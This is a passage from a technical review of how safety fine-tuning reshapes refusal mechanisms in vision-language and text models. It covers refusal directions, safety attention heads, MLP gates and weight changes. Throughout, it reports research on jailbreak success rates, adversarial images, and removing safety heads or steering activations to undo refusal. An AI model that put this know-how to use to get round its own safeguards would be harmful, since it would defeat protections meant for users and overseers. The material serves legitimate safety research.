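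Some of the findings hold on either reading. Within the tuned checkpoint, all requests are on the same scale, and harmful grounding requests lie much closer to harmful text than harmless grounding requests do. In the base checkpoint, the difference was slight. Training therefore brought the representations of harmful text and harmful grounding requests closer together, relative to the distance between harmful and harmless text, but it is unclear which of them moved.

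To see how far an axis has turned, researchers use cosine similarity. For two vectors a and b it is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (||a|| ||b||)

A cosine of 1 means two directions are the same, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they are opposite. In the example, the old and new axes have a cosine of 0. Fine-tuning starts from the base checkpoint's weights, so the coordinates of the residual stream should keep roughly the same meaning. The comparison therefore makes sense between a base checkpoint and its successor, but would make little sense between two models trained from scratch.

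Evidence from text models suggests that refusal directions rotate during training. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained three pretrained models with three methods, and every method moved the refusal direction. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) covers five models that learned to generate harmful code. Their harmfulness directions rotated from those of the original aligned models by an average of 54.4 degrees without a defence and 20.4 degrees with the defence that the paper proposes. The cosine of 54.4 degrees is about 0.58, so a one-unit activation along the new direction would project only about 0.58 units onto the old one.

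The activations and the axis can also move at the same time. Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, fine-tuned the text model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on just ten harmful examples and made two measurements. In what they call anchored analysis, they kept the original model's refusal directions and tracked how strongly harmful requests aligned with them. In comparative analysis, they estimated the directions again after training and measured how far they had drifted. For a single direction, their drift score reduces to

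drift = 1 − |cos(old direction, new direction)|

Alignment with the original directions fell steadily during training, while drift rose. The comparative analysis was needed to detect the drift, and the anchored analysis to show what happened to the requests.

These results come from training that weakened refusal, or that started from models with no chat training, so they don't show how far the axis turned when Shayegani and colleagues trained finished VLMs on at most a few hundred refusals. Checking this would take little compute, since it only requires scoring both checkpoints' activations for the same requests on both the old and new axes. The requests have moved if the tuned activations score high on the old axis, and the axis has moved if the base activations already score high on the new one. That study's published representation results don't include this comparison.

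### Training activations to cross a fixed boundary

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MMALIGNER*, instead fixed the axis before training. They chose a refusal direction in the original VLM and then trained the model to move harmful image requests along it. They applied the method, also called MMAligner, to LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-NeXT, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Llama-3.2-11B-Vision.

At every layer, the method randomly pairs harmful text prompts that the model refused with harmless ones and averages the cosine similarity between the paired activations. It selects the layer with the lowest average, where the activations for refused and harmless prompts are least alike. The direction d is the difference between the two groups' mean activations at that layer, scaled to length one.

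Zhang and colleagues then estimated how far along d an activation must go to trigger a refusal. They took 20 harmless image requests, pushed the activations along d by different amounts, and found the smallest push that turned the answer to each request into a refusal. The median of these 20 pushes is the refusal boundary, τ.

Before training anything, they tested whether the boundary separated refusal from compliance by shifting each VLM's activations on 50 harmless image requests by the distance τ. Shifting them towards refusal made the models refuse 68% to 92% of the requests. The same shift in the opposite direction produced refusals in at most 8% of cases, and a shift at right angles in at most 18%. The direction taken from text therefore affected how the models responded to image requests, which is good evidence that the inherited refusal mechanism still worked in these VLMs.

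Harmful image requests often failed to reach the boundary on their own. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 92% of harmful text prompts lay beyond the boundary for text, but only 43% of the equivalent image requests lay beyond the one for images. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the shares were 32% for text and zero for images. Zhang and colleagues conclude that adding an image lets harmful requests bypass refusal without removing the mechanism behind it.

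Training then aims to bring harmful image requests just past the boundary. If h(x) is the activation of request x at the chosen layer, its distance beyond the boundary is

δ(x) = (h(x) − mean(harmless image requests)) · d − τ

Let δ be a harmful request's position minus the boundary. One penalty, log(1 + e^(−δ)), is large when the request falls short of the boundary. Another, δ² when δ is positive and zero otherwise, is large when the request goes too far past it. If the boundary is at 5, a harmful request at 2 has δ = −3, so the first penalty is about 3.05 and the second is zero. A harmful request at 9 has δ = 4, so the penalties are about 0.02 and 16. Before weighting, their sum is smallest slightly past the boundary. Further penalties keep the activations of harmless image requests close to their original values.

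Zhang and colleagues trained on 200 pairs of text and image prompts from MM-SafetyBench. The table shows refusal rates on harmful image requests from the rest of that benchmark and from VLGuard, which they did not train on.

| VLM | MM-SafetyBench, before | MM-SafetyBench, after | VLGuard, before | VLGuard, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 25.4% | 100% | 8.4% | 100% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 29.2% | 99.2% | 21.2% | 99.8% |
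| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 36.5% | 100% | 47.5% | 100% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 61.3% | 100% | 67.9% | 100% |

Supervised fine-tuning on the same amount of data averaged only 67.3% on MM-SafetyBench. The penalty for overshooting had little effect on safety, but without it all four models scored lower on MMBench, a test of general visual ability. With it, average scores fell by about 1.1% on MMBench and 1.6% on MMStar, a similar test. Both tests use ordinary questions, so they don't measure how often the models would refuse a harmless request that looks dangerous.

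The "before" figures need some caution. Elsewhere in the paper, LLaVA-1.5-7B refuses about six (0.62%) of the 972 harmful image requests drawn from MM-SafetyBench. In the table, it refuses about 196 (25.4%) of a subset of 772. These figures can't both be right if refusals were counted the same way. The improvement is very large either way.

MMAligner's penalties all depend on activations at the chosen layer, so training can change weights up to that layer, but the penalties provide no gradient for later weights. The later layers, which convert the shifted activations into a refusal, must therefore be essentially the ones the VLM already had. This is stronger evidence that training amplifies an existing mechanism than a rise in the activation profile could be. The trained models also kept at least some of their ability to comply with harmful requests. When Zhang and colleagues pushed activations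 back along d, up to 30% of answers to these requests were coherent and harmful, depending on the model.

MMAligner rewards the model for moving activations along an existing direction, and its results show that strengthening this signal is enough to produce near-total refusal. Supervised fine-tuning rewards only the words of the refusal, so ordinary safety training might produce the same behaviour through different internal changes.

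### How training objectives shape the profile in text models

There is direct evidence from text models that different training methods take different routes. Nguyen and colleagues started from pretrained versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B and trained each with three objectives:

- supervised fine-tuning on refusals and ordinary answers
- supervised fine-tuning in which written reasoning about whether the request is safe comes before the decision
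- ORPO, a form of preference optimisation

They then recalculated the refusal direction at every layer and plotted its length divided by the average length of the activations there. Activations tend to grow with depth, so the raw length would make late layers look important by default. For example, a direction of length 10 among activations of average length 100 gets 0.10, while one of length 30 among activations of average length 600 gets 0.05.

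In Qwen3-8B, after ordinary supervised fine-tuning and after ORPO, the normalised length peaked at around layers 22 to 30 and then declined, whereas after training with reasoning it rose gradually through the network without a sharp peak. Nguyen and colleagues report much the same contrast in Llama-3.1-8B. In Gemma-2-9B, ORPO instead produced its largest values in late layers.

Despite these differences, the three versions of Qwen3-8B did about equally well on StrongREJECT, a set of jailbreak tests. Attacks succeeded between 3.8% and 7.4% of the time, down from 33.3% before training. The versions differed more in over-refusal, which ranged from 24.0% to 62.4% on XSTest. Models with similar results on a test of harmful requests can evidently have differently shaped profiles, so a profile found after one kind of safety training may not apply to another.

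Cosine similarity separated the methods in the same way. In all three models, the directions from ordinary supervised fine-tuning and ORPO were more similar to each other than either was to the direction from training with reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues take this as a sign that reasoning creates a distinct route to refusal. Timing may be a simpler explanation for some of the difference. A model that reasons first can settle on refusal after the prompt ends, so a weaker signal at the end of the prompt might only reflect a later decision. The same problem arose with VisionReasoner-7B.

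The training data also differed between methods. The two supervised methods used 20,000 prompts, of which 4,000 concerned safety, while ORPO used 11,179 because it needs pairs of better and worse answers. Differences between ORPO and the others could therefore come partly from the data. The starting models also had no chat training, so the comparison covers learning to follow instructions as well as learning to refuse, and does not test a model already trained for chat before and after safety fine-tuning.

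No comparable study of activation profiles seems to exist for VLMs. Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026), in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, compared supervised fine-tuning with three preference methods, including ORPO, in VLMs. However, they compared only the models' behaviour, and they studied questions that the image can't answer rather than harmful ones.

Another study of text models is relevant to interpreting changes in late layers. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked whether models refuse harmful requests in the same way as they refuse questions beyond their knowledge. Each of their 213 prompt sets contains a harmful request, a question beyond the model's knowledge, and a closely matched version of each that the model should answer. To get a direction for each kind of refusal, they subtracted the activations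 of the answerable version from those of the refused one, which holds topic and wording nearly constant.

Released chat models learn knowledge refusals and safety refusals at different and often undisclosed stages, so a difference between the directions might simply reflect training history. To control for this, Son and colleagues further trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it in the same way, first on knowledge refusals and then on safety refusals, and analysed both the original and tuned versions. This makes the last stage of training uniform but can't erase the effects of the developers' earlier training.

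The two directions were most similar in the early to middle layers, as the table shows. A cosine of 1 would mean that both kinds of refusal had the same direction.

| Text model | Highest cosine, original | Highest cosine, tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.794 | 0.745 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.789 | 0.750 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 0.711 | 0.699 |

Further training changed this overlap only slightly. The directions could still have moved, because each cosine compares two directions within one checkpoint and would stay the same if both rotated together.

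A component specific to the kind of refusal became pronounced only in the final layers. When Son and colleagues translated the difference between the two directions in those layers into vocabulary, words such as "illegal" and "privacy" appeared on the safety side, and words about availability and uncertainty appeared on the knowledge side. They suggest that the model first commits to refusing and then specifies the reason. If so, a new rise in the late layers after safety fine-tuning could reflect the explanation the model has learned to give rather than an added refusal gate.

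### Large changes at unimportant layers

Researchers can also run the same prompt through two checkpoints and calculate the cosine similarity between their activations at each layer. A low value shows that training has changed the direction of the activation at that layer. For several reasons, it does not show that safety depends on that layer.

A layer's activations can change after safety fine-tuning even if its weights do not, because the residual stream carries forward what earlier layers add. Training that alters a single early layer can therefore change the activations at every later layer. The change may also lie along directions that later layers don't use, or reflect something other than safety, such as a new output format.

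Cosine similarity can also miss important changes because it ignores length. A refusal signal that doubles in strength without changing direction still has a cosine of 1 with the original. It therefore helps to measure the length of refusal directions too, as Nguyen and colleagues did.

High cosine similarity can also mislead because most of an activation has nothing to do with refusal, so whole activations look alike even when the part related to refusal differs. In the Qwen model that Son and colleagues studied, the activations for the two kinds of refusal had a cosine similarity of 0.98, while the directions derived from them had a similarity of only 0.79.

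Showing that a layer affects a model's behaviour requires an intervention. Nguyen and colleagues used activation patching to estimate how much each layer affected refusal in their text models. The estimated effects peaked in late layers under all three training objectives, whereas the refusal direction was often longest in the middle layers.

Which layers matter most depends on the intervention. In the version of Gemma-2-9B trained with reasoning, pushing activations towards refusal at layers 22 to 26, where the refusal direction was longest, lowered the attack success rate by 18.8 points. Pushing at the five layers that patching had ranked highest, all of them later, lowered it by only 5.8 points. The earlier push may have had a larger effect because more layers remained to act on it.

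*Depth-Dependent Safety Geometry in Vision-Language Models* (2026) draws the same distinction for VLMs, between how well a layer distinguishes harmful from harmless inputs and how much intervening there controls refusal. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) cites earlier work in which probes found directions that predicted refusal but had no causal effect. MMAligner uses only the first criterion, choosing the layer where activations for harmful and harmless text are least similar. Its pushing experiments confirm that the chosen layer can control refusal, but not that it does so better than other layers.

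Shayegani and colleagues found the difference in the middle and upper layers of their two VLMs. Because they projected activations without intervening on them, their results do not establish that training produced the difference in those layers or that refusal depends on it there. Restoring the tuned checkpoints' activations to their base values, one layer at a time, would show which changes the new refusals need.

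## Attention before and after safety training

A refusal profile doesn't show which attention heads carry information about a photograph to the end of the prompt, or whether safety fine-tuning changes which heads do this.

"Safety-relevant attention" can mean attention weight, the share of a head's attention that falls on a harmful word, an image region or a safety instruction. It can also mean the function of safety heads, which are heads whose removal makes the model refuse fewer harmful requests or whose output separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Training can change either without changing the other.

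A short literature search found no study that measures attention weights in the same VLM before and after safety fine-tuning. It found one that compares safety heads in this way, but that study counts the heads and doesn't track individual ones. The rest of the evidence is indirect and comes from single VLM checkpoints, text models, or a VLM trained for something other than safety.

### Where a head looks and what it contributes

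The mix of information that a head copies is a sum of value vectors v, one from each position it can read, multiplied by attention weights w that add up to 1:

output = w_1·v_1 + w_2·v_2 + … + w_n·v_n

An attention head's effect on refusal depends on both its attention weights and its value vectors. Suppose a head puts a weight of 0.30 on a weapon in a picture, and the value vector there has a component of 2 along the refusal direction. The head then adds 0.30 × 2 = 0.6 towards refusal. If training cuts the weight to 0.10 but raises the component to 6, the head still adds 0.6, even though its attention to the weapon has fallen by two-thirds.

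Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, tested the effects of a head's attention weights and its output separately in text models. In Llama-2-7b-chat, they disabled one to five heads that mattered across a whole set of harmful requests. They either flattened each head's attention, so that it weighted all available positions equally, or kept its attention weights and shrank its output almost to nothing. Flattening raised the attack success rate by an average of 68 percentage points on one benchmark and 63 on another. Shrinking the output raised it by 2 points on the first and made no difference on the second. There was also little overlap between the ten heads ranked highest by each method.

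Zhou and colleagues conclude that safety heads work by extracting crucial information from the prompt, and they suggest that redundancy elsewhere in the network may hide the effect of shrinking a head's output. But shrinking the output also removes whatever the head extracted, so lost information can't easily explain the whole gap between the effects of shrinking it and flattening the head's attention. A flattened head still outputs an average of everything before it, and this unusual output could itself disrupt refusal. Either way, a study that uses only one of these methods may miss heads that the other would find.

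### Attention to harmful words and image regions

Xiao, Cui and colleagues (2026) made the most direct measurement of attention weight in VLMs, in *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models*. They studied one checkpoint each of Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-12B-IT, at the layers where adding a refusal direction raised refusal most. When a question contained openly harmful words and the model refused, those words received 16.23% of the attention on text. When the harm came from the image and the model failed to refuse, the image tokens with a harmful meaning received only 2.98% of the attention on the image. Xiao and colleagues conclude that these models don't attend enough to visual risks to trigger refusal.

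The two percentages are hard to compare, because an image usually has many more tokens than a question. Suppose a question has 12 tokens, two of them harmful, and an image has 256 tokens, eight of which cover a weapon. An attention head that weighted all tokens evenly would give the harmful tokens 16.7% of its text attention and the weapon 3.1% of its image attention. Both figures are close to the reported ones, so the gap alone doesn't show that the models gave the image too little attention. How the cases were selected also matters, because the models had refused the text requests and answered the image ones.

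Xiao and colleagues also read 200 unsafe answers from Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct. They found that 37% ignored the dangerous part of the image, while the other 63% addressed it but raised no safety concern. One answer, for example, identified the object as a firearm and then gave advice on swapping its components. Most of the unsafe answers evidently used the relevant information from the image, so extra attention to the object might not have produced a refusal.

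Attention to a harmful region also depends on how the user phrases the request. *Attention Misses Visual Risk* (2025) presents attention maps for requests from MM-SafetyBench and FigStep. Attention to the unsafe regions stayed weak when a safety prompt came before the question, but increased when the question included context about the image. A before-and-after study should therefore try several wordings, because a change may appear with only some of them.

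Such a study looks feasible, since *Self-Rewarding Vision-Language Model via Reasoning Decomposition* (2025) made a similar comparison for a VLM before and after reasoning training. Attention to the image rose in layers 0 to 7, fell in layers 8 to 13 and rose again in layers 14 to 27, with the largest increase (10.2%) at layer 6. The paper measured attention to the image as a whole and did not test whether the change affected behaviour, so the results don't establish that attention moved from the middle layers to the early and late ones. The description of the method is also confusing, because it gives the sample as 1,000 images and then as 50, and reports decreases on a distance measure that can't be negative.

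A safety version would need to track harmful regions specifically. For models tuned on VLGuard, it should also track the opening words of the question, because those models learned to use them as a shortcut to refusal.

### Safety heads in vision-language models

To find safety heads, Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Spot Risks Before Speaking! Unraveling Safety Attention Heads in Large Vision-Language Models*, trained a probe on each head's output at the last prompt token to separate malicious MM-SafetyBench prompts from safe ones. With 10% of the data for training, probes on more than half of the heads were over 80% accurate, which was too many to single out particular heads. *Internal Activation Revision* (2025) reports a similar result for a VLM in which average probe accuracy stayed above 90% from the sixth layer on. Zheng and colleagues therefore reduced the training data to as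 few as two examples. Only a small group of heads still gave accurate probes, and the paper calls these safety heads.

Removing 32 of these heads lowered the refusal rate on MM-SafetyBench by 15% and had almost no effect on MM-Vet, a test of general visual ability. Zheng and colleagues repeated the experiment with adversarial images, which contain subtle noise designed to make a model comply.

| Safety heads removed | None | 16 | 32 | 64 |
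|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success on adversarial images | 65.1% | 70.8% | 69.9% | 93.4% |
| MM-Vet score | 30.8 | 32.0 | 33.7 | 29.3 |

Removing the first 32 heads made little difference here, and most of the increase came after removing the next 32. Zheng and colleagues detected refusals by looking for standard phrases, so a model too damaged to answer sensibly could also appear to comply. The MM-Vet score in the table is evidence against serious damage. However, the paper elsewhere describes a significant drop in MM-Vet after 64 heads are removed, which is hard to reconcile with the table. The table also has no column for 64 randomly chosen heads, so it can't show that the increase is specific to safety heads.

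*Self-Aware Safety Augmentation* removed only five heads. It ranked heads by how much their removal changed the final-layer activations on harmful requests, and excluded those that also ranked highly on ordinary image questions. It reports increases in attack success of 59% and 67%, which are effectively percentage points because the rate on previously refused requests started at zero.

The effect across all harmful requests would be smaller. If a VLM initially refused 20 out of 100 requests, a 59-point rise among those 20 would add about 12 points to its overall attack success rate. The paper also gives an average increase of 47%, which must include some weaker results.

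Neither of these removal experiments compares checkpoints. To compare them, Zheng and colleagues counted the safety heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B and in a version tuned on VLGuard. The tuned version had more safety heads, and its refusal rate on MM-SafetyBench was 81.28%, up from 41.92%. This is evidence against the idea that tuning removes safety-relevant behaviour. A simple move from one set of heads to another also seems unlikely, because it would have left the number of heads about the same. But a count can't show whether the original heads kept their role, and the study did not report removing heads from the tuned checkpoint.

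More heads can pass the probe test even if none has gained a new safety function. For example, a single change in an early layer could make many later heads look better at detecting harm. The tuned model also refuses about twice as often, so some probes may be detecting the upcoming refusal rather than harm.

The probes may also respond to the type of picture. The malicious and safe prompts in MM-SafetyBench differ only in their images, and probes on the vision encoder alone separated them with about 93% accuracy. The safety heads still seem to capture something more general, because a detector trained on their outputs on MM-SafetyBench also classified 88.6% of VLGuard examples correctly.

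Zheng and colleagues also report that adding vision to a language model reduces the number of safety heads. They appear to base this on running LLaVA with and without an image in the prompt. That comparison shows that the input affects these heads, but it doesn't show what vision-language adaptation did to them.

### Safety heads shared by related text models

Text models provide better evidence about individual heads. Zhou and colleagues ranked the heads of Llama-2-7b-chat and Vicuna-7b-v1.5, two chat models built from the pretrained Llama-2-7b. They used a score called Ships, which measures how much removing a head changes the model's response to harmful requests. They also used Sahara, a search procedure that finds groups of heads using this score. The ten highest-scoring heads of the two models overlapped significantly, whether the researchers removed heads by flattening their attention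 or by shrinking their outputs.

This much overlap would be surprising if each round of chat training had built its own safety heads from scratch. The pretrained model probably already contained heads useful for refusal, and both rounds used them. The comparison is indirect because it involves two models trained from the same pretrained model, not that model before and after training.

Zhou and colleagues then replaced the attention parameters of the safety-trained chat model with those of the pretrained model and left everything else unchanged. The combined model was nearly as safe as the original chat model, so most of its refusal did not depend on the changes that training had made to the attention parameters. Attention weights could still have shifted, even with the pretrained parameters, because heads calculate them from the residual stream, which the other trained parameters also affect.

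Vicuna is also the backbone of LLaVA-1.5-7B, which suggests a possible link to VLMs. *Self-Aware Safety Augmentation* adapted the method of Zhou and colleagues to that VLM and found the most important heads mainly in the early layers, as the original method had in text models. This would be consistent with the VLM inheriting its safety heads from the backbone, but confirming that would require comparing the two models head by head.

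### Training that spreads safety over more heads

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found safety heads mostly in the middle and upper layers of four text models, rather than in the early layers. One of the four was Llama-2-7B-Chat, which Zhou and colleagues had already studied.

The difference probably comes from the scoring. Huang and colleagues measured how much each head's output projected onto the refusal direction, which favours heads that write to that direction themselves. Zhou and colleagues measured the total effect of removing a head, so an early head can score highly by supplying information to later ones. Anyone who used one method on a base checkpoint and the other on its fine-tuned version could easily mistake the difference in scoring for relocation.

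Attention heads that score highly for writing to the refusal direction seem to contribute to it. Son and colleagues switched off the five heads most closely associated with the direction that knowledge refusals and safety refusals share. In all three text models, this reduced the projection onto the direction more than switching off random heads did. Copying the five heads' outputs into a model's runs on prompts it should answer raised the projection. They caution that this doesn't identify the whole circuit.

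Huang and colleagues also showed that training can change how many heads refusal depends on. They further trained the four chat models on refusals of 256 harmful instructions, along with ordinary answers to harmless ones. During the refusal examples, they switched off each head with a probability of one half, so the models couldn't rely on a few particular heads. Before this training, removing a moderate number of top-ranked heads sharply increased harmful answers. Afterwards, the increase was much more gradual.

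The trained models also resisted attacks better. Under one automated jailbreak attack, the share of harmful answers fell from 71% to zero in Llama-2 and from 100% to 21% in Qwen-2. Over-refusal changed by less than 2.5 points in each of the four models.

This before-and-after comparison in text models shows that training can change how safety behaviour is distributed across heads. The change could be relocation, if the original heads became less important, or added redundancy, if they kept their role and other heads learned to do the same job. The removal curves can't distinguish the two because the researchers re-ranked the heads for each prompt. The comparison is also with the original models, so it doesn't separate the effect of switching off heads from the effect of the extra refusal training.

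Training could also increase refusal by weakening heads that work against it. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) identified such heads in text models that reason before answering. Removing 3% of these heads reduced the probability of harmful output to below 10%. A before-and-after study that looked only for heads that support refusal would miss this change.

### From attention to MLP blocks

After attention heads carry information about harm to the end of the prompt, a further step must turn it into a refusal. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2026) traced this step in 18 pairs of text models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, each made up of a pretrained model and its post-trained version.

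They separated what each layer's attention adds to the residual stream from what its MLP block adds. Probes on these additions measured harm recognition. To measure refusal, they converted the residual stream into scores z for the words in the vocabulary and calculated

refusal evidence = log(sum of e^z over refusal words) − log(sum of e^z over compliance words)

The amount of refusal a block writes is the change in this quantity across the block. Suppose an MLP block raises the evidence from 0.5 to 2.0 on harmful requests and from 0.5 to 0.7 on harmless ones. It writes 1.5 on harmful requests and 0.2 on harmless ones, so its harm-selective writing is the difference, 1.3.

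Harm was easier to read from the attention additions than from the MLP additions in all 36 models, especially in early layers. Post-training did not systematically make harm easier to read, but it increased harm-selective writing by the MLP blocks in all 18 pairs and by attention in 12. The median share of positive MLP writing that came from the last quarter of the network rose from 23% to 64%.

This looks more like an added gate than amplification of an existing mechanism, because the pretrained models seem to have had little tendency to promote refusal words. Their MLP blocks favoured refusal words over comparable sets of control words by a ratio of only 1.10, where 1 would mean no preference, compared with 4.20 after post-training.

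The increase in MLP writing is better established than its move to late layers. Weng and colleagues measured the post-trained models with a chat template and the pretrained ones at the end of the raw input. When they used the same input and position for both, the increase remained in all six pairs they tested, but the layers varied. Reading vocabulary scores from the residual stream may also favour late layers, where activations are closest to the form of the output. The post-training also taught the models to chat as well as to refuse, so some of the changes may not come from safety training.

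Weng and colleagues tested the connection between attention and the MLP blocks on matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests. They copied attention additions from the harmful request into the harmless one at selected layers, which often made the model refuse the harmless request. They then repeated the copying but restored the original MLP additions at later layers. The table gives the number of refusals per 100 harmless requests, with reasoning switched off.

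| Text model | Unmodified | Harmful attention copied in | Later MLP additions restored as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | 24 | 14 |
| Qwen3-8B | 11 | 39 | 14 |
| Gemma4-12B | 14 | 58 | 16 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 29 | 29 | 31 |

In the first three models, the copied attention caused refusals mostly through the later MLP blocks. In a control on separate prompts, restoring MLP additions removed 26.5% to 82.8% of the effect on refusal evidence, depending on the model, while restoring attention additions at the same layers removed at most 19.2%. Which MLP layers are restored seems to matter less, since restoring randomly chosen later ones also removed a good part of the effect. Qwen3.5-9B didn't follow the pattern, and effects on behaviour were weak in the models that reasoned before answering.

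It isn't clear that safety fine-tuning does the same in VLMs. In the two VLMs that Shayegani and colleagues measured, the shift towards refusal began in the middle layers, but a late step that writes the refusal could still follow it. Timing could also complicate the comparison. In six text models that reason before answering, Weng and colleagues could still detect harm from the activations throughout the reasoning, but the MLPs wrote refusal strongly only as the answer began. This adds to the doubt about end-of-prompt measurements in VisionReasoner-7B.

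### Testing an apparent relocation

Suppose a future study of a VLM finds two heads, at layers 10 and 20, whose attention to the harmful region of an image changes as follows. All the numbers are invented.

| Head | Base checkpoint | Safety-tuned checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 10 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Layer 20 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Total | 0.35 | 0.35 |

Each head's attention weights add up to 1 separately, so attention doesn't move between layers. When the weight fell by 0.20 in the layer-10 head, that head's weight on other positions in the prompt rose by the same amount. In the layer-20 head, the reverse happened. The unchanged total is therefore a coincidence and doesn't show that attention moved from layer 10 to layer 20.

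Researchers could test whether the function moved by switching off the heads in both checkpoints and measuring how often each checkpoint refuses harmful requests. The table shows one set of results for the base checkpoint and three possible sets for the tuned one.

| Heads switched off | Base | Tuned: function moved | Tuned: function stayed | Tuned: function shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 60% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
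| Layer 10 | 15% | 93% | 25% | 88% |
| Layer 20 | 58% | 20% | 94% | 90% |
| Both | 14% | 18% | 24% | 20% |

In the base checkpoint, refusal depends on the layer-10 head. If tuning has moved this function to the layer-20 head, switching off the layer-10 head barely affects refusal in the tuned checkpoint, while switching off the layer-20 head reduces it to 20%. If the function has stayed in place, refusal still depends on the layer-10 head, even though that head now attends less to the harmful region. If the two heads share the function, either can support refusal alone, so refusal falls only when both are switched off.

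The test that removes both heads should also be run on the base checkpoint. If its refusal rate were 55% with the layer-10 head removed and 15% with both removed, the layer-20 head would already have been an effective backup before safety training.

Researchers would also need to switch off random heads at the same layers, to check that the drop in refusal isn't just the result of general damage to the model. To link the result to attention weight, they would have to block only the layer-20 head's attention to the harmful region. If refusal stayed near 95% with that attention blocked but fell to 20% with the whole head switched off, the head would be supporting refusal with information from elsewhere in the prompt.

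## Changes in weights, neurons and learned features

Safety fine-tuning changes a model's weights, which in turn changes its activation and attention profiles. Anyone with the checkpoints from before and after fine-tuning can calculate the weight change exactly by subtracting one set of weights from the other, but finding out what the change does is harder.

### Three kinds of safety training on an artificial language

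In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) studied this difference in small text models trained on synthetic data. They controlled every stage of training, so they could compare the same model before and after safety fine-tuning, a comparison that is rare even for text models.

In the study's artificial language, each input combines task tokens, which stand for operations such as designing, with text tokens, which stand for what the operation applies to, such as a bicycle or a bomb. Neither part is unsafe by itself. Designing a bomb is unsafe, but designing a bicycle or giving the history of bombs is not, so the model has to learn which combinations to refuse. It refuses by producing a single "null" token.

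Jain and colleagues first trained the models to use the language and follow instructions, then compared three kinds of safety fine-tuning. Below, L(good) is the loss on the preferred answer and L(bad) is the loss on the unwanted one. A lower loss means the model gives the answer a higher probability.

- Supervised fine-tuning minimises L(good).
- Unlearning minimises L(good) − γ·L(bad), so it also makes the unwanted answer less probable. The constant γ sets how much this second part counts.
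- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) also uses both losses, but measures each against its value in the model from before safety fine-tuning.

All three made the activations for safe and unsafe inputs form separate clusters, most clearly in the deeper layers. The researchers measured this by comparing an activation's distance from the two cluster means:

τ(x) = ||a(x) − mean(unsafe)|| − ||a(x) − mean(safe)||

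A positive value means the input is closer to the safe mean. The gap between safe and unsafe inputs was wider after DPO and unlearning than after supervised fine-tuning. The unsafe cluster also changed shape during training, until one direction accounted for nearly 62% of its variance, compared with 12% for the safe cluster. This resembles the single refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues found in released chat models.

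### The left null space

To find out what drives the clusters apart, Jain and colleagues examined the first weight matrix of the MLP block in each of the last two layers. If W is the matrix before safety fine-tuning and ΔW is the change, the trained matrix turns an input a into

(W + ΔW)a = Wa + ΔWa

The output is therefore the original output plus an addition.

A matrix can't necessarily produce outputs in every direction. The directions at right angles to everything it can produce make up its left null space. (The ordinary null space is different. It contains the inputs that the matrix turns into zero.)

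Suppose W turns any input (a, b) into (2a, 0). Its outputs are always horizontal, so the vertical direction is its left null space. Suppose training then adds a ΔW that turns (a, b) into (0, 3b). The table shows the outputs of both matrices for three invented inputs.

| Input | Original output | Addition | New output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe (1, 0) | (2, 0) | (0, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Unsafe (1, 1) | (2, 0) | (0, 3) | (2, 3) |
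| Unsafe but disguised (1, 0.1) | (2, 0) | (0, 0.3) | (2, 0.3) |

The original matrix, W, gives all three inputs the same output. The addition shifts the output for the openly unsafe input in a direction that W cannot produce. It does not change the output for the safe input and barely changes the output for the disguised one.

Jain and colleagues found much the same pattern in their models. The output directions of ΔW lay largely in the left null space of W. ΔW had an effect close to zero on safe inputs and a larger effect on unsafe ones, and most of that effect came from a few directions.

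In GPT-style models, the first MLP matrix usually has about four times as many outputs as inputs, so at least three-quarters of the output directions are out of its reach. Even a random change would fall mostly in the left null space, so the first result would mean little on its own. Jain and colleagues compared the safety-tuned model with one given further training on ordinary instructions, whose ΔW lay in that space to a much smaller extent.

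In the sum above, the original output Wa remains, and the added term lies mostly in the left null space. The paper's abstract describes unsafe inputs as aligned with the null space, which could wrongly suggest that training replaces their original activations.

The researchers then scaled the weight change ΔW by a factor α. Raising α from 0 to 1 and beyond separated the clusters further. In the example, α = 2 would move the unsafe input to (2, 6) and leave the safe one at (2, 0). Values above 1 made the supervised model more resistant to jailbreaks without harming its performance on safe inputs. This result is better evidence than the geometry alone because it links the weight change to behaviour.

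### An added gate, at least in small models

Of the four outcomes, an added gate best fits these results. In the example, the second coordinate already distinguished safe from unsafe inputs before training, but W did not use it. Training added a component that uses this coordinate and barely changes the response to safe inputs.

The results suggest that safety fine-tuning did not remove compliance with harmful requests. Jailbreaks still worked on one DPO model 31.5% to 97.2% of the time, depending on the type of attack. Like the disguised input in the table, the successful jailbreaks produced activations close to those of safe inputs and were barely affected by ΔW.

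The evidence for the gate has two limitations. The weight analysis focused on the last two layers because the clusters were most distinct there, so training may also have changed earlier layers. The models also learned to refuse with one fixed token in an artificial language, which may favour a simpler mechanism than refusal in natural language needs.

Jain and colleagues found similar clusters in Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B, but for these models they compared the pretrained versions with the released chat versions, so the clusters may partly reflect chat training.

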